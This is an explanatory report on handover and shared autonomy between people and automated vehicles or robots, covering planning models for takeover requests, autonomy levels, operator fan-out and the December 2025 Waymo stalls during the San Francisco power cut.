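The route planner's transfer probability, ρ, is the chance that the messages the planner chooses will succeed. In the earlier example, the short route took an average of 10 + 20(1 − p) minutes, and the long route took 18. With a chime and then an alarm, p is 0.85 and the short route averages 13 minutes. If the approach road leaves time for only one chime, p is 0.5 and the short route averages 20 minutes, so the car should take the long route.

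With more messages and more conditions, the arithmetic gets too long to do by hand, so Wray's estimate of ρ comes from k simulated handovers:

ρ ≈ (number of successful runs) / k

If the true probability is 0.85, an estimate from 100 runs will typically be off by about 0.04. That error seldom changes the choice of route unless p is close to 0.6, where the two routes are equally good. More simulated runs reduce the error but cannot correct a wrong assumption about how drivers respond.

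### When one failure makes another more likely

The two attempts are unlikely to be independent. A driver who misses the first chime because they are absorbed in a film will probably still be absorbed ten seconds later.

Suppose half of all drivers are attentive and half are absorbed, and neither group changes during the handover. The chime works on 90% of attentive drivers and 10% of absorbed ones, and the alarm works on 95% and 45%. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.7, so a designer who tested each message once would see no difference from the previous example, but giving two messages produces quite different results.

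| Messages | Success if independent | Short route (minutes) | Success if the driver's condition persists | Short route (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, soft | 0.75 | 15 | 0.59 | 18.2 |
| Soft, loud | 0.85 | 13 | 0.75 | 15 |
| Loud, loud | 0.91 | 11.8 | 0.85 | 13 |

With two chimes, the short route now takes slightly longer than the 18 minutes of the long one, so a planner that treated the chimes as independent would choose the wrong road. After a missed chime, the probability that the driver is absorbed rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the chance that the next chime works falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

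The handover POMDP can represent this because the driver's condition is part of its state and carries over from one second to the next. It can also represent the opposite effect, in which a chime makes the driver look up without taking the wheel and so prepares them for the alarm. Only data on repeated messages to the same people can show which effect is stronger.

A sensor helps by detecting which kind of driver is in the car before the planner chooses the first message. If an eye tracker could do this perfectly, the car would give attentive drivers a chime first and absorbed drivers an alarm straight away, followed by a second alarm if needed. About 85% of handovers would succeed, as with two alarms for everyone, but the average number of alarms per handover would fall from 1.3 to about 0.8. Real sensors are less reliable, so the benefit would be smaller.

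### Asking a question before it matters

The car could also check whether the driver is attentive by asking a question. In *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs*, Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues studied a limited kind of request, in which the car asks the driver to identify an object while it continues to drive. In an "environment query", the car cannot recognise the object and needs the driver's answer. An "attention query" looks the same, but the car already knows the answer and asks only to check or raise the driver's attention.

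Thirty-nine people played a ten-minute web game in which a car drove along a straight road and met an object every ten seconds. When the car prompted them, they had four seconds to identify the object by pressing a key. For part of the game they also had to solve arithmetic problems. Every third object came with an environment query, and the game was equally likely to put an attention query on the object just before it, on the one before that, or on neither.

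The arithmetic slowed people's answers by 364 milliseconds on average and reduced the share of correct answers by 7%. Distracted people answered the environment query 154 milliseconds faster, an improvement of about 7%, if they had received an attention query ten seconds earlier. At 110 km/h, a car travels less than 5 metres in that 154 milliseconds. The attention query did not significantly improve their accuracy, and it had no significant effect on people who weren't doing arithmetic.

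Pant and colleagues then used the game data to fit a POMDP with two levels of attention, and computed a policy for when to query the driver. Each attention query carried a small penalty, to avoid tiring the driver. In simulation, 98.2% of answers to environment queries were correct under this policy, compared with 92.8% without attention queries. The policy used fewer than one attention query for each environment query. A simpler rule, which triggered an attention query whenever the driver seemed more likely to be inattentive, used almost three and achieved 95.9%.

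The simulated drivers came from the same fitted model that the policy used, so they matched its assumptions exactly. Oddly, the real participants became faster but not significantly more accurate, whereas the simulated drivers became more accurate but hardly any faster. Pant and colleagues suggest that the game may have limited the effect on accuracy because it allowed only one attention query every ten seconds. They planned a further experiment to test the policy with people, but for now the gain in accuracy is a prediction of the model.

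A question from the car can reveal that the driver was already attentive, or it can make the driver attentive. A planner should model the first effect in its observation probabilities and the second in its transition probabilities. Feng warns that the two are hard to tell apart, because a driver may look at the blocked lane only because the car has just asked about it. On a test track, conversation changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but it is still unclear whether it improved their takeovers. In the 20-second example, a 10-second question would leave time for only one message, so the car would have to ask the question before the countdown begins.

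Drivers may not mind if their car asks them non-critical questions. In an online survey by Pant and colleagues, 45 of 56 people said they would want this if it helped them respond better in a critical situation. People who have to answer such questions on every journey might feel differently.

### Predicting the first seconds of driving

The handover POMDP ends in success once the driver has taken the wheel. Sun and colleagues' program then starts adjusting its simulated driver to match the real one, so that it can predict whether the real driver is about to crash.

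The program keeps 20 versions of the simulated driver, with different settings for delay and errors of judgement. It compares the path each version would have taken over the last half-second with the real driver's path, and gives more weight to the versions that match best. Then it simulates the next three seconds and issues a warning if it predicts a collision. The settings can change over time, because a driver who has just looked up from a book may be recovering quickly.

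In 89.5% of the 200 episodes that ended in a collision, the program gave a warning at least half a second beforehand. The same simulated driver without human limits did so in 41.5%, and a method that assumed every vehicle would keep its speed and direction did so in 22%. The program warned at least one second ahead in 80.5% of the episodes and at least two seconds ahead in 58.5%. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 56 metres in two seconds, which may be enough time for it to begin braking but not to arrange another handover.

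All 200 episodes ended in a collision, so this test cannot measure how often the program would raise a false alarm. On real roads, the false alarm rate could matter more than the detection rate. If one takeover in 1,000 led to a collision and the program gave warnings in 5% of the safe ones, it would give about 50 false warnings for each collision. A safety system that braked at every warning would soon become dangerous, because most of its braking would be unnecessary.

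The eye-tracking data also leave some doubt about the program's estimates. When the program estimated that a driver was judging distances unusually badly, the eye tracker usually recorded abnormal gaze at the same time. But the program detected no such problem during about half of the periods of abnormal gaze, so it seems to capture only part of how a driver's perception changes after a takeover.

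A designer could also use such a model before the handover, by simulating how drivers in different conditions would manage the road ahead and counting only safe takeovers as successes. If 85% of drivers took the wheel in time but a tenth of those then left their lane, the probability of a safe takeover would be about 0.77. The planner could raise that probability by slowing the car first, or by requesting the handover on a straight road instead of just before a bend.

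## When to ask for help, and how much autonomy to use

A louder alarm makes a driver more likely to take the wheel, but it also interrupts whatever they were doing, and a machine that needs its operator all day saves that person little work. Many machines can request less than a handover, such as approval before a risky action or supervision while they carry it out. The planner then has to decide how much help each action needs and whether the help is worth the interruption.

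Suppose a hospital delivery robot comes to a heavy door. It opens such doors by itself 70% of the time, and each failure delays it by ten minutes, so trying alone adds an average delay of three minutes. A person could certainly open the door, but interrupting them is as bad as a delay of c minutes. The robot should ask only if c is below 3. For a porter standing in the corridor, c might be 1, and for a nurse giving an injection it might be 30. A planner with no term for c would ask either of them, because it would ignore the harm of interrupting them.

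Designers also need to know how often a machine will require attention. Its neglect time is how long an operator can leave it alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. A robot vacuum cleaner might run for an hour in an empty room but only five minutes in one full of cables. Neglect time therefore depends on the plan as well as the machine. A planner that accounts for how disruptive interruptions are might save the room full of cables for when the owner is free to help.

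### Four levels of autonomy

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe a competence-aware system (CAS) that chooses each action together with a level of autonomy, which determines how much human help it gets. They use four levels, which differ from the SAE levels for cars.

- **No autonomy:** a person performs the action.
- **Verified autonomy:** the machine asks for approval and acts only if it gets it.
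- **Supervised autonomy:** the machine acts while a person watches, ready to override it.
- **Unsupervised autonomy:** the machine acts with nobody involved.

The machine can receive four feedback signals from the person: approval or disapproval under verified autonomy, and an override or no feedback under supervised autonomy. The feedback profile, λ, gives the probability of each signal for a particular action, situation and level of autonomy.

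Like the two-controller model, a CAS extends a stochastic shortest path problem. A state is a pair (s, l), where l is the level the machine has just used, and an action is a pair (a, l′), where l′ is the level for the next step. T(s, a, s′) describes what happens when the machine acts, and τ(s, a, s′) describes where a person takes it after assuming control. The probability of moving from s to s′ depends on the chosen level:

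- No autonomy: τ(s, a, s′)
- Verified: λ(approval) · T(s, a, s′) + λ(disapproval) · [s′ = s]
- Supervised: λ(no feedback) · T(s, a, s′) + λ(override) · τ(s, a, s′)
- Unsupervised: T(s, a, s′)

The term [s′ = s] is 1 if the state stays the same and 0 otherwise. It is included because the machine stays where it is when its request is denied. If a person approves 80% of a robot's requests to cross a road, and the robot succeeds in 95% of approved crossings, a request leads to a successful crossing with probability 0.76.

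Overrides have a positive probability in the supervised case but not in the two-controller model. However, a CAS has no counterpart to that model's transfer probability, ρ, because Basich and colleagues leave out the transfer process to concentrate on the choice of autonomy level. A supervisor who decides to override is therefore in control immediately.

The planner minimises a total that combines the costs of the action, of operating at the chosen level of autonomy, and to the person. These costs can depend on the previous level as well as the next one, so a designer can assign a higher cost to calling a supervisor over than to keeping one who is already watching.

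### Limits on the machine's choice

An autonomy profile, κ(s, a), lists the levels the machine may use for each action in each situation, and the planner considers only policies that stay within these limits. The limits may come from the law, ethics, or a designer's caution about a new machine.

Basich and colleagues' example of a car that must enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle shows why the limits have to vary. Before the car moves out, the profile allows only two levels, "no autonomy" and "verified autonomy", so the car either leaves the manoeuvre to a person or asks permission. Once it is in the oncoming lane, the profile allows only "no autonomy" and "supervised autonomy". Stopping there to wait for an answer would be dangerous, so the car has to keep going and rely on the person to override it if necessary.

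A very strict profile can permanently rule out the best level, while a very loose one gives the machine more policies to search and more chances to act at an unsuitable level. Basich and colleagues recommend a profile that is strict where failure would be serious, such as near pedestrians or in poor visibility, and looser elsewhere.

### Learning which level is cheapest

The designer usually cannot say in advance how often a person will approve or override an action, so the system estimates this from experience. Suppose a car has to cross many similar junctions. Each supervised crossing carries a penalty of 1 for the supervisor's attention, plus 10 if the supervisor overrides the car, and each manual crossing carries a penalty of 5. If q is the probability of an override, the average penalty for a supervised crossing is 1 + 10q, which is lower than the penalty for a manual crossing when q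 is below 0.4.

If the car starts by treating every value of q as equally likely, its estimate after k overrides in n supervised crossings is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After one override in ten crossings, the estimate is about 0.17 and the expected cost of supervision is 2.7, so the car should continue under supervision. But before the first crossing, the estimate is 0.5 and the expected cost is 6. A car that always picked the level with the lowest expected cost would therefore stay with manual driving forever, just as the one-step drone planner never gives the operator another try.

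The car therefore has to try autonomy levels that do not yet look best. In Basich and colleagues' method, gated exploration, it occasionally tries a level next to its current one, more often if that level has a low expected cost. If the autonomy profile forbids the new level, the car must first get a person's permission to add it to the profile.

Basich and colleagues define a system's competence in a situation as the level of autonomy that would be optimal if the system knew exactly how the person would respond. Competence therefore depends on both the person and the machine. The same car's competence at these junctions is supervised driving with a supervisor who overrides 30% of crossings, but manual driving with one who overrides 60%. The highest level that the person permits is not always optimal, because it may lead to more interventions.

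They prove that the system eventually settles on its competence, whatever its initial estimate of the person's feedback. The proof assumes that the probabilities of the person's responses do not change over time and that the system keeps encountering every combination of situation and action. It also requires an unbroken sequence of levels that the person would allow, from the starting level to the best one. Because the car moves only one level at a time, it could get stuck at verified autonomy if the person would accept unsupervised driving but refuses to supervise.

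People's feedback changes at first, as they learn what the machine can do. Basich and colleagues argue that the feedback should stabilize if the machine's abilities stay fixed, and suggest a training period to speed this up.

### A delivery robot and a blocked lane

Basich and colleagues tested the method in simulation, with a robot that delivered packages on a campus and had to cross roads and open doors. Some crossings had poor visibility, which the robot's model did not include. Doors were blue, green or red, and the meaning of the colours changed from building to building. At obstacles, the robot started with only the two lowest levels of autonomy.

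For a single repeated delivery, the share of actions at each level changed as follows.

| Level | Delivery 0 | Delivery 25 | Delivery 100 | Delivery 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

After a period of heavy supervision, the robot stopped using both middle levels because they were not worthwhile on this route. By delivery 150, it used the best level in nearly all the states it could still reach. Across the whole campus, the share was about 90%, because the robot had stopped visiting most places and learned nothing more about them.

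When every delivery had a random start and destination, the robot needed about 450 deliveries to learn to choose the best level of autonomy almost everywhere. The two experiments used roughly 275 and 375 feedback signals, most of them early on. Those signals came from help the robot needed anyway, so the learning created no extra work for the person.

In the blocked-lane problem, the car chose the best level of autonomy in almost 90% of states after fewer than 60 feedback signals, and eventually passed the obstacle without any supervision. A real car should not drive unsupervised after so little feedback unless that feedback is very reliable. Here the feedback came from a program that behaved as the theory assumes, and Basich and colleagues left trials with people for later work.

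### When the person sees something the machine does not

A person's answers can look random to a machine that lacks the information behind them. Suppose someone always lets a robot open light doors and never lets it open heavy ones, but the robot's model records only whether a door is closed. If half the doors are heavy, the robot records a 50% approval rate. A CAS treats each answer as independent, so it estimates that it will need two requests per door on average, but the person will refuse every request at a heavy door.

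A follow-up, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), uses this apparent inconsistency as a sign that the model is missing something. The program looks for an action it has taken at least 30 times in the same state without learning to predict the response. It then checks which unused sensor features correlate with the responses, retrains its feedback model with the most promising one, and tests the result on the quarter of the data it had set aside. If the predictions improve enough, it adds the feature to the state.

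The simulated campus now had doors of different weights that opened by pushing or pulling, and the feedback included 5% random noise. The available features included misleading ones, such as a door colour that matched the door's weight throughout one building. With random deliveries, the extended robot found the features that mattered and chose the best level of autonomy in nearly all states. The original CAS improved by only a few percentage points.

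For a single repeated delivery, the original CAS used the best level in less than 40% of the states it had visited, and its costs stayed well above its predictions. The extended robot did much better, but it failed to find the missing feature for crossings because it used only one crossing on that route and so had no data on how the person's answers varied with visibility. This approach also depends on the robot having a sensor for whatever the person notices.

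### A supervisor who rarely steps in

Supervised autonomy treats a lack of overrides as evidence that the machine is doing well, but it may also mean that the supervisor isn't watching. Suppose the junctions in the earlier example are so difficult that the car needs correction at half of them. A careful supervisor overrides it each time it needs correction, supervised driving has a cost of 6, and the car learns to leave these junctions to a person.

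A careless supervisor notices only one problem in five. The car is therefore overridden at 10% of crossings, calculates a cost of 2, and chooses supervised driving. It now makes a mistake that nobody corrects at 40% of crossings. More experience only increases the car's confidence in its estimate, because the supervisor does override it 10% of the time. The car has correctly learned its competence, as Basich and colleagues define it. It might next request to drive unsupervised, and a supervisor who has noticed few problems may well agree.

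The convergence proof does not exclude this case, since a person can be consistently careless. The follow-up paper rules it out by also assuming that the machine's own model is accurate enough wherever it may act autonomously, and that the person knows the machine's abilities well enough to stop actions it cannot perform. According to the paper's discussion, these assumptions may not hold in practice, and there are plans for signals people can use to say they are unsure.

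A designer can correct the car's estimate by also recording what went wrong. If an uncorrected mistake costs F, the true cost of supervised driving with the careless person is 2 + 0.4F, which exceeds the manual cost of 5 when F is above 7.5. If a mistake costs as much as an override, the total is 6, the same as with the careful supervisor. In practice, an uncorrected mistake at a junction could cost far more than an override.

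The system could also distinguish between silence from a supervisor who is watching and silence from one who isn't. If the careless supervisor misses problems by looking away at 80% of crossings, an eye tracker could identify the other 20%, where the override rate would be 50%. However, gaze is only a rough guide to attention, for both supervisors and drivers. Verified autonomy requires the person to answer, but a user who approves a software agent's requests without reading them gives evidence as poor as the silence of a supervisor who isn't watching.

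A nervous supervisor causes the opposite error. If they override the car at half of all crossings when only a tenth need it, the cost of supervision also rises to 6, so the car learns to leave easy junctions to a person. This wastes effort but is less dangerous than learning from someone who never steps in.

### One operator for several machines

If a machine needs help only now and then, its operator can look after others in the meantime. Olsen and Goodrich, in their 2003 work on metrics for human–robot interaction, call the number of machines one person can manage the fan-out. In terms of neglect time and interaction time, which is how long the operator spends on a machine each time it needs attention, the estimate is

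fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

With a neglect time of 9 minutes and an interaction time of 1 minute, each machine needs the operator for one minute in every ten, so one person can manage ten machines. Better machines that run longer unattended can raise this number, as can a better interface that shortens each interaction. If each interaction took 30 seconds, the estimate would rise to 19.

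The estimate assumes that the machines' requests for help never overlap. If all ten ask at once, the last waits 9 minutes for the operator, and the average wait is 4.5 minutes. Even on an ordinary day, some requests will probably overlap. If both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with the same averages, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 2 minutes with ten machines and about half a minute with five.

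A 9-minute wait is harmless for a vacuum cleaner but not for a car in the middle of a junction. The fan-out estimate also leaves out the time the operator needs to understand each new situation, unless the designer counts it as part of the interaction.

### Robots that bid for help

When several robots need help, the system needs a way to order their requests. First come, first served is simple, but it may send the operator to a robot that would have managed alone. It also ignores how good the operator is at each task, though the robots may lack this information.

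Costen, Gautier and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, describe a system in which the robots bid for the operator. At each step, every robot calculates

bid = (best expected reward if the operator acts next) − (best expected reward if the robot acts next)

A central program sends the operator to the robot with the highest positive bid, and the rest continue by themselves. If one robot's expected reward is 6 with help and 4 without, it bids 2. If another's is 20 with help and 19 without, it bids 1. The first robot gets the operator, even though the second has the more valuable task.

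The operator's skill is an unknown number θ, as in Costen and colleagues' earlier work on hidden parameters. All the robots share one belief about θ and update it whenever the operator succeeds or fails. Helping one robot can therefore improve decisions about the others, but a robot that considers only its own tasks has no reason to include this benefit in its bid. Costen and colleagues add it to the reward:

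new reward = (1 − α) · task reward + α · expected fall in the variance of θ

If the operator succeeds at a task with probability θ and every value of θ is equally likely at first, the variance of θ is 1/12. One attempt lowers it to 1/18, whether the operator succeeds or fails. The designer chooses α, which sets how much this information counts.

A single planner for all the robots would account for these effects without a bonus, but its set of states grows exponentially with the number of robots. In a test with two robots and ten tasks each, it took 10.5 minutes per decision. The bidding system took 2 minutes and did about as well when α was between 0.4 and 0.6. It learned too little about the operator at lower values and put too much effort into learning at higher ones. With a third robot, the single planner's time rose to about 193 minutes per decision.

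In another simulation, four robots followed routes through city blocks and sometimes got stuck until the operator intervened. Their average reward was about −132 with bidding, compared with −200 for an earlier method that assumes the operator's success rates are known. Bidding also did better on a general grid with two to eight robots. The average reward per robot fell as the number of robots grew, because they shared one operator.

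The people in these tests were simulated and their skill stayed constant, so a long queue could not tire them. Two minutes is also too long for a car to calculate a bid at a junction, although Costen and colleagues expect faster code to reduce this. When bids are equal, their system helps the lowest-numbered robot, which is harmless for an occasional tie but a poor way to choose among many machines with the same problem.

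### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars may also ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation spiked and created a backlog.

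Waymo's remote staff answer questions from the cars, as the company's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains, and the car's software can reject their advice. The staff do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. The confirmation request still works much like verified autonomy, because the car waits for a reply before crossing.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that traffic signals began to fail around noon, and that its cars coped without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for help rose well above their usual number and replies slowed. Some cars stopped at junctions with dark signals while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

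Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that the total includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting each stop as a separate car.

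Even so, the delays had serious effects. SFCTA, reporting on a city hearing in March 2026, lists at least 63 manual retrievals and at least three cars that hindered emergency services. Cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge in requests also delayed Waymo's answers on its hotline for first responders, who were trying to clear the road. In comments to the regulator, city agencies, including SFMTA, also said that emergency dispatchers had faced long waits.

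Waymo's staffing figures show why a spike in requests is hard to handle. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. If a request took 30 seconds, each car would have to run for about 21 minutes between requests, by the fan-out estimate. That may be realistic on a normal day, especially as not every car is on the road. But a car that requested help at every dark junction might need an answer every minute or two, and hundreds of cars met dark junctions that afternoon. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars in operation.

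Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for backup remote staff. More staff would shorten the queue, but most would have little to do until the next disaster.

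Planning could help too, if the planner accounted for the current wait when deciding whether to request help. Suppose a confirmation usually takes 10 seconds and a detour around the junction takes 3 minutes. The car should normally ask. If the wait has grown to 10 minutes, it should take the detour, or park somewhere harmless before it reaches the junction. It should not cross an unclear junction merely because help is slow, since that would make the trip less safe to save time.

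Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of confirmation requests they send. The blackout marker resembles the missing features in Basich and colleagues' follow-up, because a dark signal is easier to interpret if the car knows that the whole district has lost power. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now also triggers an internal alert, so that staff can respond sooner.

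The order in which cars get help also matters. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. It warned that this is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. Costen and colleagues' bids have the same weakness. The bid for a car at the front of a blocked line would reflect only that car's delay, even if moving it would also free the five cars behind it.

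### What regulators have done since

California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved new rules on April 28, 2026. They allow the police to cite companies for traffic violations by their driverless cars, according to *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026). Sierra Daily News reports that the rules also set training and qualification standards for remote staff and require companies to report immobilised vehicles. Companies must also direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official order. In September, the Public Utilities Commission issued a proposed decision, *Track 1A Decision* (CPUC, 2026), in the proceeding for which Waymo had filed its timeline.

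U.S. Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistance, and none disclosed how often staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot estimate the cars' neglect times. Network delays also varied, and the companies seem to be setting their own safety limits. Markey's office has called for a federal investigation and announced work on legislation.

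Robotaxis stalled in San Francisco again during the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, when more than 100,000 people crowded the waterfront. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that some cars ran out of battery power and that tow trucks could not reach them through the traffic, so some removals took three to four hours. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to require companies to adapt their routes in real time during emergencies and show through testing that their cars can handle large events. The company would have had to send the cars that ran out of power away from the crowd while they still had enough charge to leave, because remote staff could not have moved them once their batteries were empty, even by responding faster.

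## When the operator takes over unasked

The stalled taxis in San Francisco were waiting for answers they had requested, but an operator can also take control without a request. Suppose a car is driving itself along the motorway towards the exit where it plans to hand over. The driver decides to visit a shop, takes the wheel, leaves the motorway early, and switches the automation back on at a junction that wasn't on its planned route.

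A complete policy has an action for that junction, but a planner may have saved time by computing actions only for the states its own plan could reach. Even with a complete policy, the car may reach the junction without having made preparations it needed. Suppose the car is electric and has just enough charge for its planned route. The detour would leave it stranded, a delay of 180 minutes, while charging beforehand takes 15. If the chance of a detour is 10%, the car would lose an expected 18 minutes by not charging, so it should charge first. If a planner gives overrides zero probability, as Wray and colleagues' two-controller model does, charging only adds 15 minutes to the expected journey time.

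### When an override is worth its cost

Banik and Hovakimyan (2025), in *Flip Co-op*, give overrides a positive probability. Their state also records who is in control. At each step, the person and the machine can each stay idle or act to change who is in control, with these results:

- If the person is in control, the machine gains control only when both act.
- If the machine is in control and both act, the person gains control for certain. This is a handover.
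- If the machine is in control and only the person acts, the person gains control with probability p. This is an override.
- If the machine is in control and the person stays idle, the machine keeps control.

The person and the machine share one cost function. It includes the cost of the state under whoever is in control, a cost h whenever the person acts, and a cost a whenever the machine does. The cost h can stand for the effort of switching attention.

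Let D be the future cost that the pair would save if the person were in control from the next step. While the machine is in control, the three sensible choices have these costs, measured from what the future would cost with the person in control:

- Leave the machine in control: D
- Override: h + (1 − p)D
- Handover: h + a

An override is at least as good as leaving the machine in control when D ≥ h/p, and at least as good as a handover when D ≤ a/(1 − p). Both can be true only if

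p ≥ h / (h + a)

With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, this threshold is 0.6. The table gives the costs when p is 0.7.

| D | Machine keeps control | Override | Handover | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | Machine keeps control |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Override |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.50 | Handover |

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) describes the threshold as the lowest p at which human intervention is worth its cost. But a handover can still be worthwhile when p is below that threshold. According to the paper's explanation of the switching rule, the machine keeps control whenever D is below h/p, which is 0.75 if p is 0.4. A handover costs only 0.5, so it is the better choice once D exceeds 0.5. The derivation doesn't show this because it never compares a handover with leaving the machine in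 control.

The meaning of p also changes between papers. In *Flip Co-op*, it is the person's "intent probability", which the paper attributes to a mismatch between the person's goals and the machine's. In *Flip-Team*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) define it as the chance that an attempted override succeeds, which a slow interface might reduce. *Principled Authority Switching* calls it override propensity, the likelihood that the person will use their authority to intervene. The equations fit the *Flip-Team* definition best, because the person incurs h even when control does not change. A designer needs to know which meaning applies, because an alarm that may rouse an inattentive driver won't help if the problem is a faulty switch.

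In all three versions, the model computes when an override would be best for both parties. It does not predict that a driver will take the wheel to visit a shop. *Flip Co-op* has a second version for a person and a machine with different costs, but its method requires both to agree, while the person is in control, on how much better or worse machine control would be. This requirement rules out many of the disagreements that lead to overrides.

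### The rule for linear systems

Finding D normally requires a value for every state, which is difficult when the state is a continuous quantity such as a car's position in its lane. The calculation is much easier for linear systems with quadratic costs. Suppose the state x contains the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its error in heading. In a linear system, the next x is the current x multiplied by a matrix, giving B̃x if the person steers and C̃x if the machine does. With quadratic costs, doubling the error quadruples the cost.

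The expected future cost is then xᵀPᴴx with the person in control and xᵀPᴬx with the machine in control, where Pᴴ and Pᴬ are matrices. If the matrices below are those for the next step, then

D = xᵀ(C̃ᵀPᴬC̃ − B̃ᵀPᴴB̃)x

A program computes the matrices before the journey, working backwards from the last step. During the journey, it only has to insert the current x and compare D with the thresholds. A person who is in control keeps it as long as D + h + a is positive. Otherwise control passes to the machine, because its advantage is at least as large as both parties' switching costs combined.

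The switching costs are quadratic in x too. When x is a single number, x² appears on both sides of every comparison and cancels, so the decision depends only on the time step. When x contains two or more numbers, an override might be worthwhile when the car is off-centre but not when it is pointing slightly the wrong way. The formula for the matrices is then no longer exact, because the minimum of several quadratic functions is not generally quadratic.

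### Simulated operators only

No people took part in the tests in these three papers. In *Flip Co-op*, a simulated vehicle drove along a straight road, around a left-hand bend and along another straight. The person's intent probability rose from 0.1 to 0.8 for the bend and then fell back.

For *Flip-Team*, Banik and Hovakimyan varied p in a system with one state variable and a threshold of 0.636. Overrides first became optimal at a p of about 0.68, and at 0.9 they were optimal in 32 of the 40 time steps. In a lane-keeping test, the switching policy reduced a bound on the worst-case cost by about 19% compared with the machine alone, but by only about 1% compared with the person alone. Overrides could never have been optimal in this test because p was 0.6, below the threshold of 0.67 given by the switching costs. Any benefit from switching must therefore have come from handovers.

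*Principled Authority Switching* tested its switching policy on a small drone descending to a target altitude over 30 steps of 0.1 seconds. The values of h and a were those in the table above, and p was 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the descent and 0.4 near the end. Over 1,000 runs, the policy had an average cost of 40.5, about 6% lower than the person alone (43.2) and 11% lower than the machine alone (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which its results do not support. The paper also describes the operator as overriding from the beginning, when p was 0.3, although its threshold rules out overrides when p is below 0.6.

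A simpler policy, which gave the person control whenever the drone was too far from its target, did worst, at 55.3. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switches, since the policy ignored the switching costs and how likely the person was to intervene.

### Estimating how often a person will intervene

The drone's planner knew p in advance, which a real planner would not. Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating it from repeated runs of the same task. For each time step, the program counts the runs in which the machine was in control and had not requested a handover, and calculates the share in which the person overrode it. Within a single run, it can update the estimate after every step:

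new estimate = λ · old estimate + (1 − λ) · (1 if the person overrode, 0 if not)

A λ close to 1 makes the estimate change slowly. If the estimate falls below the threshold, the machine should stop relying on the person to intervene and should consider alerting them. If the estimate stays well above it, the person may be intervening too often. The paper leaves evaluation of this method to a separate technical report.

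The main difficulty is that people also leave a machine alone when it is doing well. With λ at 0.9 and a starting estimate of 0.7, two steps without an override lower the estimate to 0.57, below the drone's threshold of 0.6. Alerting the operator would then become an option after only a fifth of a second of inactivity. A larger λ only delays the problem. A better estimate would count only the steps at which an override would have been worthwhile, but the machine would have to detect its own mistakes.

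### Routes that discourage takeovers

A planner can also use predicted takeovers to choose a route. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) assume that people take over less often when they trust the car. Their planner uses a POMDP in which trust is hidden. The visible parts of the state are the car's position, the type of incident ahead and whether the car can handle it safely.

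The model is based on responses from 100 people who watched driving videos online. Each person saw the car approach nine incidents: three with a pedestrian crossing, three with an obstacle in the lane, and three with an oncoming truck in the next lane. They said whether they would take over, watched the outcome, and then rated their trust from 1 to 7. Trust tended to rise when they left the car in control, and to stay the same or fall when they took over.

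The model turns trust into a belief b that the car will cope, and gives the probability that the person does not take over as

1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b · (reward for success) + (1 − b) · (reward for failure)

For a pedestrian, success is worth 3 and failure −9. If b drops from 0.9 to 0.6, z drops from 1.8 to −1.8, and the person takes over 86% of the time instead of 14%. The model with trust fitted the answers better than one in which b was fixed for each type of incident.

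On a small example map, the planner with trust chose a route with the truck first, then an empty road, the obstacle and finally the pedestrian. The planner without trust chose a route that began with the pedestrian and ended with the truck. Sheng and colleagues tested these routes on 22 people in a moving driving simulator, with 11 on each route. An alarm sounded for every incident, and the participants could take over at any time.

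People on the trust-based route took over less often and scored significantly higher on the planner's reward function (F(1, 20) = 9.14, p < 0.01). They also gave more positive answers in a survey after the drive. Nobody on either route took over for the truck. Because the two routes had the same kinds of incident in a different order, the result suggests that starting with an easy one helps. But trust fell on the trust-based route once the car reached the obstacle, and fell further at the pedestrian.

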